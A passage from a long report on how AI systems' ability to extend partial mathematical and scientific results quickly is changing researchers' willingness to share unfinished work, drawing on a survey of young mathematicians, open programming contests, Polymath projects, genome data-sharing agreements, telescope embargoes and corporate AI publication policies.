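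Mathematicians also disagree about who is invited to work on a published problem. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians did not ask for this work. Taken literally, the complaint is hard to reconcile with publishing lists of questions for anyone to answer. It makes more sense if the invitation came with the obligations Cohn describes, to explain the solution and suggest what to try next.

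### What young mathematicians say they have changed

Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers have the most reason to stop naming open problems, because they have the fewest results of their own. Brandenberger and colleagues, the three doctoral students behind the MIT survey, first questioned their own department and then opened a form to other universities from 17 September to 8 October 2026. They asked colleagues elsewhere to forward it, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference group chats. Most of the 268 respondents were in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

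Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have shaped the questions and the groups they contacted. Almost all the responses predate OpenAI's release on 6 October, so they may understate how worried people were by the end of October.

Of the 266 respondents who answered a question about their careers, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Of the 181 who answered a question about how they paid for AI, 62 percent paid for a subscription themselves, 23 percent had access through their university or department, 20 percent had it through an adviser or research group, and 12 percent got it free from an AI company. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Access matters for sharing because an author with a strong model can try to complete her own partial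 result before she posts it. Respondents shared few concerns more widely than unequal access to computing, whether or not they liked AI.

None of the multiple-choice questions asked whether people had stopped sharing their work, so the evidence on that comes from written replies. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of these replies, chosen at random.

#### What they fear

In the clearest reply about partial results, the writer says it is "no longer possible to publish" them, even on an original and interesting problem, because someone may quickly publish the full solution and a journal would then reject the partial one. Since mathematicians are judged on their publications, the writer expects people to become less open. The writer isn't hostile to AI, and is pleased that proving a lemma now takes an hour instead of days. The reply is a judgement about how journals and employers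 will behave, and the writer doesn't describe holding back any result.

Another respondent says "certainly you can't put anything in a paper" about open problems or future directions any more, because of the greater risk of being scooped. According to the press account of the survey, quite a few respondents held this view, but it is rare in the replies that Brandenberger and colleagues published. The comment also reads as advice, and the respondent does not say whether they have cut such a passage from their own papers.

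A third person loves sharing ongoing work but is afraid to after seeing collaborators' papers "killed" by AI work on the same questions. This person uses no AI and no longer knows what to work on. Problems in the literature seem too exposed, and they fear that someone will use a single prompt to solve even the problems they invent.

#### What they have done

Fewer replies describe a change in behavior. One respondent has become more reluctant to mention even finished preprints on social media, and will probably be less open about unfinished work. Another says the risk of a machine solution has put them off at least two projects on publicly known conjectures. Avoiding other people's problems harms a field in a different way from hiding one's own, because a list of open problems is useful only if people work on it.

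Some replies describe events that could make mathematicians more careful about sharing early work. A graduate student visited a research group whose members had agreed to work on their problems with little help from AI. The group presented unfinished work, and the student later sent its leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems without warning anyone first. Another respondent was beaten to a moderate result by a group that used AI, though it was difficult to tell how much the AI had contributed.

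*Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026) gives more direct evidence of changed behaviour. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, wrote in September that colleagues had told him they would no longer post on arXiv. He had also seen trainees post rushed papers because they feared others would quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. He now advises his own students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress. He suspects that mathematicians could safely be open because completing a proof took enormous effort, even with a full outline.

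In his examples, colleagues who leave arXiv are withholding work, while trainees who rush are posting sooner than they would like. The illustrative model predicts both. But these are one man's observations over a few weeks, and people who say they will leave arXiv may not do so.

Some senior mathematicians have spoken up for the young researchers. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, written six weeks after the Navier–Stokes dispute, Buckmaster (2026) says the profession has a responsibility to protect their ideas and recognise their contributions.

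#### Later questionnaires

Two later efforts will not settle how common these changes are. In October, Hagen (2026), of the University of Bristol, invited mathematicians to answer 6 or 14 open questions in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, and he posts their replies verbatim. He wanted a structured discussion in which readers can see what each writer has at stake, and says the questionnaire is not a rigorous survey. When a reader asked for real statistics, he replied that others were planning such a survey with social scientists.

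In November the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) drew attention to an anonymous poll that asks mathematicians how strongly they agree or disagree with statements about AI. Participants must have published an article in a mathematics journal in the past five years. As theHigherGeometer noted, this excludes students who have finished a doctorate but whose first paper is still with a journal. Such students are especially vulnerable if a machine extends their work. Nobody has published overall results from the poll.

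A count of papers would be more informative than either. Someone could sample arXiv combinatorics papers from before and after May 2026 and record how many end with open questions.

### The case for solving every problem

Juhász gives the fullest reply to the medallists and others who object to what AI companies are doing, although he doesn't name Tao. He asks what public benefit could justify reserving certain problems for people, as some mathematicians want. If cancer researchers could find a cure in weeks with AI, he argues, nobody would accept their running their own experiments instead because they learned more that way. He thinks the same reasoning applies to mathematical problems if they matter to the public, and if they don't, mathematicians have to explain why the public should pay for the work. He compares the objectors to a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that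 the real purpose of travel is to enjoy the scenery.

Some young mathematicians agree with him. One respondent to the MIT survey was relaxed about AI taking over the solving, because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another was contemptuous of the declaration that Tao and other Fields medallists published, writing that Navier–Stokes had been solved and the signatories should have stayed up all night reading the proof.

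Juhász's argument works well against a ban. A correct proof adds to what people know, whoever or whatever found it, and it would be odd to ask taxpayers to fund a problem that mathematicians deliberately left unsolved. The argument applies less well to proofs that nobody can read, because it rests on a checkable, human-readable proof whose techniques others can study and generalise. Alpöge's first release on the Riemann hypothesis had no readable paper, so it did not yet meet that standard.

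It also does not answer Tao's point about incentives. Anyone who shares Juhász's goal of enlarging public knowledge should worry about withheld questions as much as Tao does.

Juhász doubts, though, that mathematicians were ever as open as they now remember. He writes that the history of the subject is full of scooping, and that he has always thought twice before discussing his ideas and ongoing projects. Sometimes a colleague takes an idea on purpose, or forgets the conversation and later "independently" rediscovers it.

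## Collaboration, talks and shared drafts

In some programming contests and online mathematics projects, people have shared unfinished work far more freely than Juhász does, putting it where any stranger could copy and improve it within minutes. Most of this happened before AI systems could do research, but it shows how people behave when others can extend their work that quickly.

### Contests where anyone could copy the leader

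MathWorks, which makes the mathematical software MATLAB, ran 19 such contests between 1998 and 2012. Each lasted about a week and set a problem that nobody could solve exactly in that time, such as finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A computer scored each entry and then published the entry's code. Anyone could take the leading program, change a line and submit it under their own name. On its blog, MathWorks says an entrant could be leading at noon and be overtaken before lunch was over.

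Ned Gulley, who helped run the contests, described the entrants' reactions in *In Praise of Tweaking* (2004). Most at first found it distasteful, or even parasitic, to take first place by making a small change to someone else's program. They argued about who deserved the most credit and who was "just a tweaker". They complained about the copying more than anything else, but it also kept them coming back. Gulley thinks people mostly had a good time partly because MathWorks offered no valuable prizes. He asks readers to imagine the quarrels if Wikipedia paid contributors according to how many of their words survived.

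In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018), Miu, Gulley and colleagues analysed all 47,967 contest entries. On average, the best solution in a contest scored 40 times better than the first one. Half of the entries were nearly identical to the current leader, and only about 6 percent beat it. Among the entries that beat it, small changes outnumbered new approaches by 16 to 1, although a successful new approach improved the score about ten times as much. Entries that took the lead contained code from an average of 19 different people. But the variety of code shrank as each contest went on, and the entrants did not always settle on the best approach. In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), the same researchers found that most of the progress came from people willing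 to both copy and innovate.

MathWorks had no secret contests to compare these with. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) made that comparison in an experiment, reported in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest platform, and gave them two weeks to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School: writing a program that compares and labels genetic sequences. They randomly divided the participants into three groups of equal skill. One group could not see each other's code until the end, another could see every submission immediately, and the third worked in secret for a week and then saw everything.

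Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the open group, half of the money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Scores in the table are scaled so that the best program in the experiment gets 100.

| | Secret throughout | Open after one week | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
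| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced participation and effort. Participants in the open group reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14.1 hours in the secret group. But 30 of the 33 people who submitted programs in the open group also read other people's code, and the best program came from that group. The open group's typical program was no better than the secret group's, so the strongest entrants gained most from sharing.

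Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version of their contest only once, and they warn that openness need not produce better solutions elsewhere. Openness steered people towards approaches that already looked good, which is useful only if one of them is right. The group that began sharing after a week had the highest median score, but a single trial can't rule out luck. MathWorks had already adopted a similar arrangement. From 2004, its contests began with a period in which entrants could see only their own code.

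An author whose preprint a machine can extend within hours is in much the same position as the open group, except that nobody reserves half of the reward for her. If researchers respond as the programmers did, fewer will start long projects whose early results they would have to share, even as the field solves its problems faster.

### Seventy million to 246

Mathematicians have tried something similar on research problems. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70,000,000 of each other, the first such proof for any fixed distance. He wrote that making this number as small as possible was "an open problem that will not be discussed in this paper".

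Other mathematicians began lowering Zhang's bound on gaps between primes at once, and several of them describe the work in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014). A week after Zhang's preprint appeared, Mark Lewko remarked on a website that replacing one crude estimate would lower the bound to 63,374,611. A week later, a short preprint by Tim Trudgian lowered it to 59,874,594, and within days Scott Morrison had reached 59,470,640 in a blog post. Readers posted further improvements in the comments, then agreed to turn the post into a Polymath project, using the public collaboration format that Timothy Gowers had proposed.

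Terence Tao, who led the project, had meant to return to his other research, but he kept coming back because ten minutes of work could win him the world record for a while. The participants eventually formed five groups, each working on one stage of Zhang's argument. Almost every day for several weeks, one group improved its stage and the next used the improvement to recalculate the number. After three months they had reached 4,680.

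Meanwhile James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate at Oxford, was avoiding the project's area of work so as not to compete with it. While revisiting some of his older ideas, he found a simpler method that gave a bound of 600. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. After some discussion, Maynard and the project published separately and then worked together, and by the following spring they had lowered the bound to 246.

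The project published its research papers under a collective pseudonym, D.H.J. Polymath, and listed the participants online. Readers could look up who had contributed an idea in the blog comments. Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor without tenure, concluded before joining that his time might not count towards his promotion. He was happy for D.H.J. Polymath to have all the credit, but he considered himself a co-author and wanted to "take ownership" of his part. Maynard, who had no permanent post either, knew that hiring committees might give him little credit for it. Gergely Harcos, a more senior mathematician, heard from colleagues that a paper under a pseudonym did not deserve much effort, but he found that his part drew far more attention than his other work.

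The project's openness brought in people nobody would have thought to invite. Andrew Sutherland, whose expertise lay mostly elsewhere, noticed a self-contained computing problem and worked on it for most of the summer. Thomas Engelsma offered a database he compiled more than a decade earlier. Philippe Michel said that without the project, he and his three colleagues would never have dared to publish one of their technical improvements and would probably have forgotten it.

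Participants also had to make their mistakes in public, which most got used to. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false, and Nielsen's acquaintances told him he was brave to take part.

This was one of the most successful Polymath projects; several others stalled after promising starts. Sutherland attributes its success partly to the problem, which was famous, had a single number that measured progress, and split into nearly independent parts. Those features would also make it a good target for AI. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, the company likewise split the agents into groups and passed the best ideas between groups. A public project today would supply such agents with ideas as fast as its members posted them.

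### Twenty-two million questions

Tao started a larger collaboration in September 2024, this time with machines to check the work. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 people settled 22,028,942 questions in algebra about magmas, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. A magma may obey laws, such as $x \diamond y = y \diamond x$, which means that the order doesn't matter. For each ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, they asked whether every magma that obeys the first law must also obey the second. The answer was yes for about 37 percent of the pairs.

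Polymath had relied on moderators to read and combine contributions, which would have been impossible with 22 million statements and people who mostly did not know one another. The new project required contributors to submit their proofs in Lean, so they did not have to trust one another's algebra. Organisers still had to review the code and the definitions.

The organisers also prevented participants from scooping one another by accident. They posted tasks on a public board, where contributors claimed them by commenting. Software allowed only one person to hold a task at a time, and anyone who got stuck could give it back. In an earlier project, Tao had recorded such claims by hand. The organisers of a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean have since adopted the automated system.

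The finished paper has 34 named authors, including Nielsen, and seven of them list no affiliation. A companion document describes each author's contribution using CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles. Someone in the same situation as Nielsen in 2013 could now show such a record to a promotion committee.

The project's machines were mostly automated theorem provers, an older kind of software that searches for proofs by fixed logical rules. Language models contributed little beyond code for the project's websites and one useful guess by ChatGPT. Bolan and colleagues wonder whether they used automation too early, because the provers may have settled some questions that had more interesting, human-readable proofs. For one of the laws, participants developed a sophisticated theory that they would never have found had they known the simple counterexamples from the start.

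### Why people kept sharing

All of these people knew the rules before they shared. Entrants to the MathWorks contests knew that others would copy them, and Boudreau and Lakhani's programmers knew how the prize money would be divided. Under the Equational Theories Project's rules, participants also knew who was working on what. Without such an agreement, the same act can look like theft. For example, a student who sends a research group an AI proof that solves the group's own problem might be doing what a Polymath project would have welcomed.

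Contests and blog discussions also left a record of who contributed each idea and when. Someone whose idea was absorbed into a larger solution could still point to the original entry or comment. Priority disputes often arise because the crucial exchange took place in conversation, as it did when Selberg explained his formula to Turán.

Few of the participants needed sole credit for the result. The contest entrants were competing for a T-shirt, and Tao already had a Fields Medal. Maynard could join comfortably because he had already found the method that matters most to his reputation. It is much harder for a doctoral student to share credit for the problem her thesis depends on, because her university has to judge what she did herself and won't accept a share in a pseudonym as evidence of that.

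Most research has no agreed rules for unfinished work beyond general courtesy, and much of the sharing happens in seminars and offices, where nobody keeps a record.

### Giving a talk to people who have AI

Researchers who spoke about unfinished work used to be protected by the effort it took to build on it. A seminar guest who liked the speaker's problem had to learn the method and find a free month. Now the guest can give the problem to a model the same evening, out of curiosity, and have a proof before considering whether the speaker would mind.

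A talk usually reveals less than a preprint, but it may reveal enough for someone else to extend the work with a model. The audience hears a precise question, learns that an expert thinks it can be answered, and often finds out which approaches have failed. Huang's model needed only an exact statement and confirmation that it was true.

Suppose that each listener at a talk has a 5 percent chance of trying the speaker's problem on a strong model, independently of the others. If 30 people attend, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of them tries it. If she tells only four trusted colleagues, the chance is 19 percent. If she speaks to all 30 but asks them not to give the problem to a model, and this reduces each person's chance to 0.5 percent, the overall chance is 14 percent. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a custom of respecting such requests could protect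 a speaker about as well as telling only a few colleagues, while letting her reach a larger audience.

A speaker who shares early work only with a small circle can't easily see what she loses, because she never learns who else would have helped. Tao could ask Engelsma for his database only because he knew it existed. Small circles also tend to leave out students and people at less well-known universities, who have the fewest other ways to learn what experts are working on. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate at the University of Memphis in 2013, followed the prime gaps project with his classmates and a professor in a weekly seminar. He wrote that students rarely get to watch professional mathematicians at work.

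So far, the evidence that researchers are retreating into such circles is mainly what mathematicians said in the MIT survey and to Auffinger. A speaker can also protect herself in other ways. She can try the problem on a model before the talk, to find out before her audience does whether the model can solve it. She can also send the organiser a dated copy of her slides as a record of how far she had got.

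### Doing without a collaborator

A less worrying reason AI may reduce private sharing is that researchers need less help. A geometer who once had to explain her idea to a programmer to get a calculation done can now ask a model to write the code. This is less risky for her, but fewer people know her work well enough to find its mistakes.

Scientific teams had been growing for decades, but *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) found that single-author papers have rebounded in several disciplines. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites one study in which teams shrank among non-native English-speaking authors after ChatGPT came out, and another in which AI-related resources moved towards larger teams. Both could be true if AI lets some authors manage without a co-author who helps with the writing, while large, well-funded groups have the money and staff to use it for more ambitious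 work.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that co-authors' stated contributions overlapped less after 2022. It also suggests that scientists now rely less on collaborators from other fields to combine knowledge across fields. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) likewise finds that fewer team members take part in the same activities, though the pattern varies considerably between fields.

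These studies link the changes to the spread of language models but don't prove that the models caused them, because many other things in science changed after 2022, including how people collaborate remotely. The changes also began when researchers used AI mainly for writing and programming, so they are weak evidence of what happens when AI can supply the missing step of a proof.

If the trend continues, it could weaken an informal protection for unfinished work. Co-authors who work through an argument together can later confirm what each contributed and when, but if each works alone with a model on a separate part, there may be no human witness to either person's ideas.

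Scientists may also respond less to one another's papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics and is associated with less follow-on engagement between scientists. Most of that evidence concerns older kinds of AI, but the early data on language models looked similar. Authors who expect little response from colleagues gain less by showing them drafts.

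### Drafts in a company's tool

A researcher who consults a model instead of a colleague still sends her draft to the company that runs the model. Buckmaster and Alpöge's dispute with OpenAI made many mathematicians aware of this, because the pair had kept their drafts in one of the company's products.

AI companies' rights to use a draft depend partly on the type of account. Under the OpenAI rules that Mills described, a mathematician whose university has a business contract may not need to do anything to keep her drafts out of training, but one who pays for her own subscription has to opt out. Most of the young researchers who told the MIT survey how they paid for AI had bought their own subscriptions, so those who most fear being scooped probably often have to opt out themselves.

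An author who opts out of training still needs to know how long the company keeps her draft, which employees can read it and for what purpose, and whether the company may use a version with her name removed. OpenAI at first could not rule out that last kind of use for Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts.

A researcher's settings on an AI tool apply only to her own account. If she emails a draft to three colleagues and one pastes it into a personal account to get a summary, the company receives it under that colleague's settings, and she may never find out. The same can happen with a referee, a grant reviewer or a co-author who wants help with the English. Trusted readers therefore have to agree on which tools they use, which few researchers used to discuss when they shared a manuscript.

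### Who can answer back

In the MathWorks contests, someone who lost the lead could read the change that had beaten them and regain the lead the same day. Gulley thought this was part of the appeal. When a company's model extends a researcher's partial result, she can respond in the same way only if she has a model of similar strength.

In the illustrative model above, an author's best choice depends on whether she has a strong AI system. Suppose a rival with such a system needs six months on average to finish the theorem independently, but only a week with the author's partial result. The partial result and the remaining step are worth 1 each. An author without such a system needs a year to finish. She does better to post, with an expected value of 1.02, although she will almost certainly lose the theorem to the rival. An author with the same system as the rival can finish in a week. She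 does better to hold her result back, with an expected value of 1.92.

The author with the strong system would keep her result secret for only about a week, which would do little harm to anyone else. But if rivals would need five years instead of six months to rediscover the result independently, an author without a strong system also does better to hold back, and she may do so for a year. Unequal access can thus lead the researchers with the weakest tools to keep their work secret the longest, although they have the most to gain from other people's help.

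Companies can reduce the inequality by offering free access, but researchers may distrust the offer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon" in August 2026, in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open conjectures. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000, and Anthropic agreed to the full amount. OpenAI pledged the same. About 2,000 mathematicians soon signed an open letter against the event. They feared a flood of poor papers and that AI companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates.

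Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, persuaded the two sides to talk. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to stop working together. The trading firm XTX Markets and a nonprofit led by Tao offered support. The new plan was to publish a list of problems, give the teams 40 hours, and then have some teams spend two months improving their write-ups with mentors.

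The organisers also changed the task to finding new proofs of old results, at the suggestion of a graduate student who had signed the letter. One of the organisers began to collect theorems whose proofs are long and hard to understand, including one proof that fills an entire 1963 issue of a journal. Students can discuss such a problem with anyone, even a rival team with a better model, because somebody else got the credit for the first proof decades ago.

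## Fields that depend on experiments and data

Mathematicians are more exposed to machine-speed extension than most scientists because a posted proof contains everything a rival needs to continue it. Anyone with a strong model can start the same day, and the proof assistant Lean can check the result. A biologist's preprint can also give a rival ideas quickly, since models can propose plausible hypotheses from its background material, as Bao and colleagues found. But the rival still has to test the hypothesis, which may mean breeding mice for months or finding patients with a rare disease, and the author usually has a head start on that work.

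### What decides how exposed an author is

An author's exposure depends partly on the time and resources the next step requires. OpenAI's October proofs took only a few hours of computing each, on average. AI can shorten the planning and analysis of an experiment, but cells still need time to grow.

The incentive to share early work also depends on how easily others can check the next step. A rival who posts a proof checked in Lean can have a firm claim within hours, but a rushed biological result may be wrong, and other laboratories may take months to find out. An author who comes second with better evidence can still win some of the credit.

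Finally, the risk of sharing early work depends on who holds the data or materials needed to extend it. A doctor with tissue samples from 300 patients can announce her question at little risk, because nobody else can answer it without similar samples. An economist who works with confidential tax records is in a similar position, but one who works with published statistics faces nearly as much risk as a mathematician.

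| Field | What the next step usually takes | How others check it | What the author may hold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Computing | Lean, or expert readers | Ideas she has not posted |
| Laboratory biology | Months of experiments | Another laboratory repeats the work | Samples, animals, unpublished data |
| Genomics | Computing, once the sequences are public | Rerunning the analysis | Sequences she has not released |
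| Machine learning | Code and computing, sometimes a great deal | Rerunning the tests | Code, training data, large computers |
| Astronomy | Computing, once the observations are public | Rerunning the analysis, or new observations | Recent observations |

A laboratory biologist may still be in the "Before AI" case of the illustrative model above. She needs a year to finish. A rival who reads her preprint needs two, because the rival must first breed the animals, so she finishes first two times out of three. If a mathematician's rival can finish in a week, the mathematician finishes first about one time in fifty.

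### Genome data and the promises behind it

Genomics is the part of biology most like mathematics in that anybody with a computer can analyse a public DNA sequence. Yet genome scientists have gone unusually far in sharing unfinished work. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the Human Genome Project, shows that such sharing was not always normal in molecular biology. It records that even the Protein Data Bank used to keep some structures private for up to four years after publication.

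In late 1994, John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St Louis, who were sequencing the genome of a nematode worm, began aiming to release new data daily. In February 1996 they proposed the same for human DNA at a meeting in Bermuda. Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, large sequencing centres were expected to release every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 DNA letters automatically, preferably each day, and to send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

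Sulston and Waterston wanted to keep centres from duplicating one another's work, and to avoid suspicion that the largest centres were exploiting sequences others had not seen. Public data would also make it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet knew, because a published sequence is no longer new.

Many people at the meeting worried about errors. One said that colleagues were uncomfortable "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see when something had gone wrong. The geneticist Maynard Olson boycotted the meeting, and later said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to tell whether its machine was running properly. A month earlier, even Sulston's centre had been releasing data weekly, not daily.

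Funders helped enforce the principles. Williams (2010) notes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that centres that did not comply could expect black marks when they next applied for grants. Waterston recalled that sequences nobody else could see "didn't count" towards the reference genome. Sharing was also easier for the centres than it is for a doctoral student, who depends on being first. Funders paid the centres to produce data for everyone, and the centres faced little direct competition.

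The centres still wanted to publish the first analysis of their own data. In January 2003 about 40 people met in Fort Lauderdale to settle the responsibilities of data producers, users and funders, and the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) reports what they agreed. Producers would release data immediately and without restriction, and publish an early description of the analyses they planned. Users would cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing a major paper about the data. Funders would pay for the producers to do their own analysis. Because the agreement put no restrictions on use, producers depended on users' courtesy and were asked to accept occasional breaches as a "necessary risk".

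A 2009 meeting in Toronto extended early release to other large biological data sets. It encouraged producers to publish a "marker paper" describing the data and their plans. It also recommended that any period reserved for the producers cover only analyses of the whole data set and ideally end within a year. The consortium sequencing the pig genome published such a paper, *Pig genome sequence*, laying out its plans for analysis and publication. Announcing plans helped these scientists because the community had agreed to leave the announced analyses to them for a while. Mathematicians have no such agreement, and some now say they are afraid to list any future directions.

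The Toronto agreement called for early sharing from only some projects. A single investigator testing a hypothesis was not asked to make the data public until the paper came out, so a scientist with a good unfinished idea could keep it to herself.

#### How well the promises held

Participants in Toronto reported that outsiders had published many papers using early data, and that these had rarely affected the data producers' own publications. But the promises depended on goodwill. In *Unpublished genomic data*, the editors Nanda and Kowalczuk (2014) call them "gentlemen's agreements" and describe a case at their own journal, *BMC Genomics*. In 2013 the journal published a study of 103 fungal genomes, some of which their owners had not yet published. The study's authors had not told these owners about it. After discussions, the authors removed nine genomes from the analysis, only two of which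 were under a formal embargo. Nanda and Kowalczuk point out that reviewers and editors can't be expected to know the conditions on every genome.

A survey of genetic epidemiologists suggests that researchers occasionally published on shared data before they were allowed to. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (Simpson, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports the survey, which received 175 completed replies in 2010, a response rate of 27 percent. Forty-five respondents had contributed data to a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) database that let other researchers use the data but often barred them from publishing for a set period. Two of the 45 said that another group had published on their data before the period ended. They volunteered this in a free-text answer, so there may have been more cases. In an earlier case, the journal retracted the paper, and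 the scientists' institution and the NIH reprimanded them, but the paper stayed online.

More contributors complained about the length of the period than about breaches, and 56 percent said it was too short for the analyses they wanted to do. Fourteen percent of all respondents had decided not to apply for NIH money because of the sharing policy. They mostly blamed consent forms or national laws, and only six people said they did not trust the system.

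AI could make accidental breaches more common. The researchers who did the fungal study could have read the conditions and asked the owners, but someone who sets an agent to search thousands of public data sets for publishable findings may never look at the page where a consortium lists its plans.

During the pandemic, scientists disagreed about whether to attach conditions to data. The UCSC Genomics Institute's *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* describes a letter asking researchers to post coronavirus genomes in databases that let anyone reuse the data freely. GISAID, another database, sets conditions on its users. Such conditions give depositors more protection but make the data harder to combine with other sources.

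### Exclusive-use periods

Astronomers protect the people who plan observations by keeping the data private for a time. An astronomer who wins time on the James Webb Space Telescope normally has 12 months of exclusive access before the archive opens her observations to everyone. Others can't download the data during that period, so they can't break the rule by accident.

The telescope's first months showed how quickly other teams can publish without such a period. In July 2022 its operators released the data from some early programmes immediately. Within about a week, two teams had posted preprints reporting the same pair of apparently very distant galaxies. Only one of the teams belonged to the programme that had planned the observations. Both used ordinary software and their own expertise, well before AI agents could do such an analysis.

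As a compromise, ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, let anyone download its data as soon as it had verified them, according to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*. The data's producers asked only to be the first to publish genome-wide analyses, and had nine months after submitting the data to do so. Anyone could publish on one gene or a few without asking, and the period ended early if the producers published sooner. The project's web pages showed the deadline for each data set. By 2019 ENCODE had dropped the nine-month period.

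The compromise barely restricted other scientists, because most of them wanted to look up particular genes, and it reserved for the producers the analysis they cared about most. The mathematician with half a proof could similarly let others use her method on any problem except the theorem she is trying to finish.

AI could make exclusive periods less necessary for some scientists and more necessary for others. An astronomer with a strong model may finish in two months an analysis that used to take ten, which would make a 12-month period longer than necessary. The same goes for the geneticists who said their embargo was too short. But an outsider who has prepared the analysis in advance can run it the day the period ends and have a paper by that evening. An author who lacks a strong model, or who also has to teach, therefore needs the full period more than before.

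An exclusive period protects researchers only while other people don't have their data. Once an archive is public, good questions are scarcer than data. An astronomer who mentions at a conference that an odd class of star in an old survey deserves a second look gives away as much as a mathematician who names a promising conjecture.

### Machine learning: open papers and closed companies

Machine learning researchers commonly post preprints before peer review, and others can often test a new method within days by running code. AI can also do much of the work of extending it. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, agents handled the engineering but not the research as a whole. An academic who posts a promising method therefore gives rivals the part that AI does least well.

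The rivals may also have far more computing power. A university group might show that a method works on a small model, and a company can then try it on a large one. The company doesn't need to publish the result, so the group may never learn whether the method worked at that scale.

Leading AI companies used to publish important methods. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety.

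Google DeepMind later became more guarded too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers (reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now.

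DeepMind's six-month embargo resembles a genome consortium's reserved period, except that outsiders can't see the work in the meantime. Some methods may be out of date by the time DeepMind publishes them, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in about six months in 2026.

Some of the reported withholding had little to do with protecting a head start. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarises the same report, adds that former researchers described the company holding back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If a company suppresses unflattering results, other scientists see only the comparisons that favour it, which can mislead them permanently, whereas delaying a method slows them down. These accounts come from a few insiders, so they don't show how often this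 happened.

Companies that keep research secret may lose some of their scientists. Fortune (2026), using figures from the research firm Zeki, reported in August that DeepMind was losing researchers and advanced engineers to rivals. Of those who had left in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the figures are weak evidence for it, because Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the training methods of their best models private. A scientist who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to choose either of them.

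Companies are still willing to publish results that don't reveal how their models work. OpenAI released its October mathematics papers but not the model that wrote them. Academic mathematicians can use the theorems but can't apply the method that produced them to their own problems.

### What openness is worth to later research

Two studies in genetics measure what other scientists lose when access is restricted. Both examine cases where access changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

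In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont held patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics needed costly licences to use the mice and had to report to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont also claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a simple form and a small fee.

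*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) compared later research on mice made by these methods with later research on mice that the agreements did not cover. Scientists who create a new kind of mouse publish a paper about it, and later users usually cite that paper, so the study tracked citations to 2,223 such papers until 2006. About a tenth of the mice fell under the agreements. Most of the others were made with a technique whose patent holder, the University of Utah, had never enforced its rights, so they show roughly what would have happened without the agreements.

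After the agreements, papers on the newly accessible mice received 21 percent more citations a year than they otherwise would have. The gain grew from 15 percent in the years to 2003 to 32 percent in 2004–2006. Most of it came from senior scientists and institutions that had never used that mouse. Citations from papers with keywords new to the mouse rose by 25 percent, while those from papers with only keywords already associated with it did not change significantly.

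Differences in the earlier restrictions on the two kinds of mice also help to explain the gain. Few scientists had been able to get Cre-lox mice at all, and opening access raised citations in basic research journals by 78 percent. Laboratories could already get Onco mice but feared legal claims if they found something commercially useful. The gain for these mice was in applied journals, where citations rose by 56 percent.

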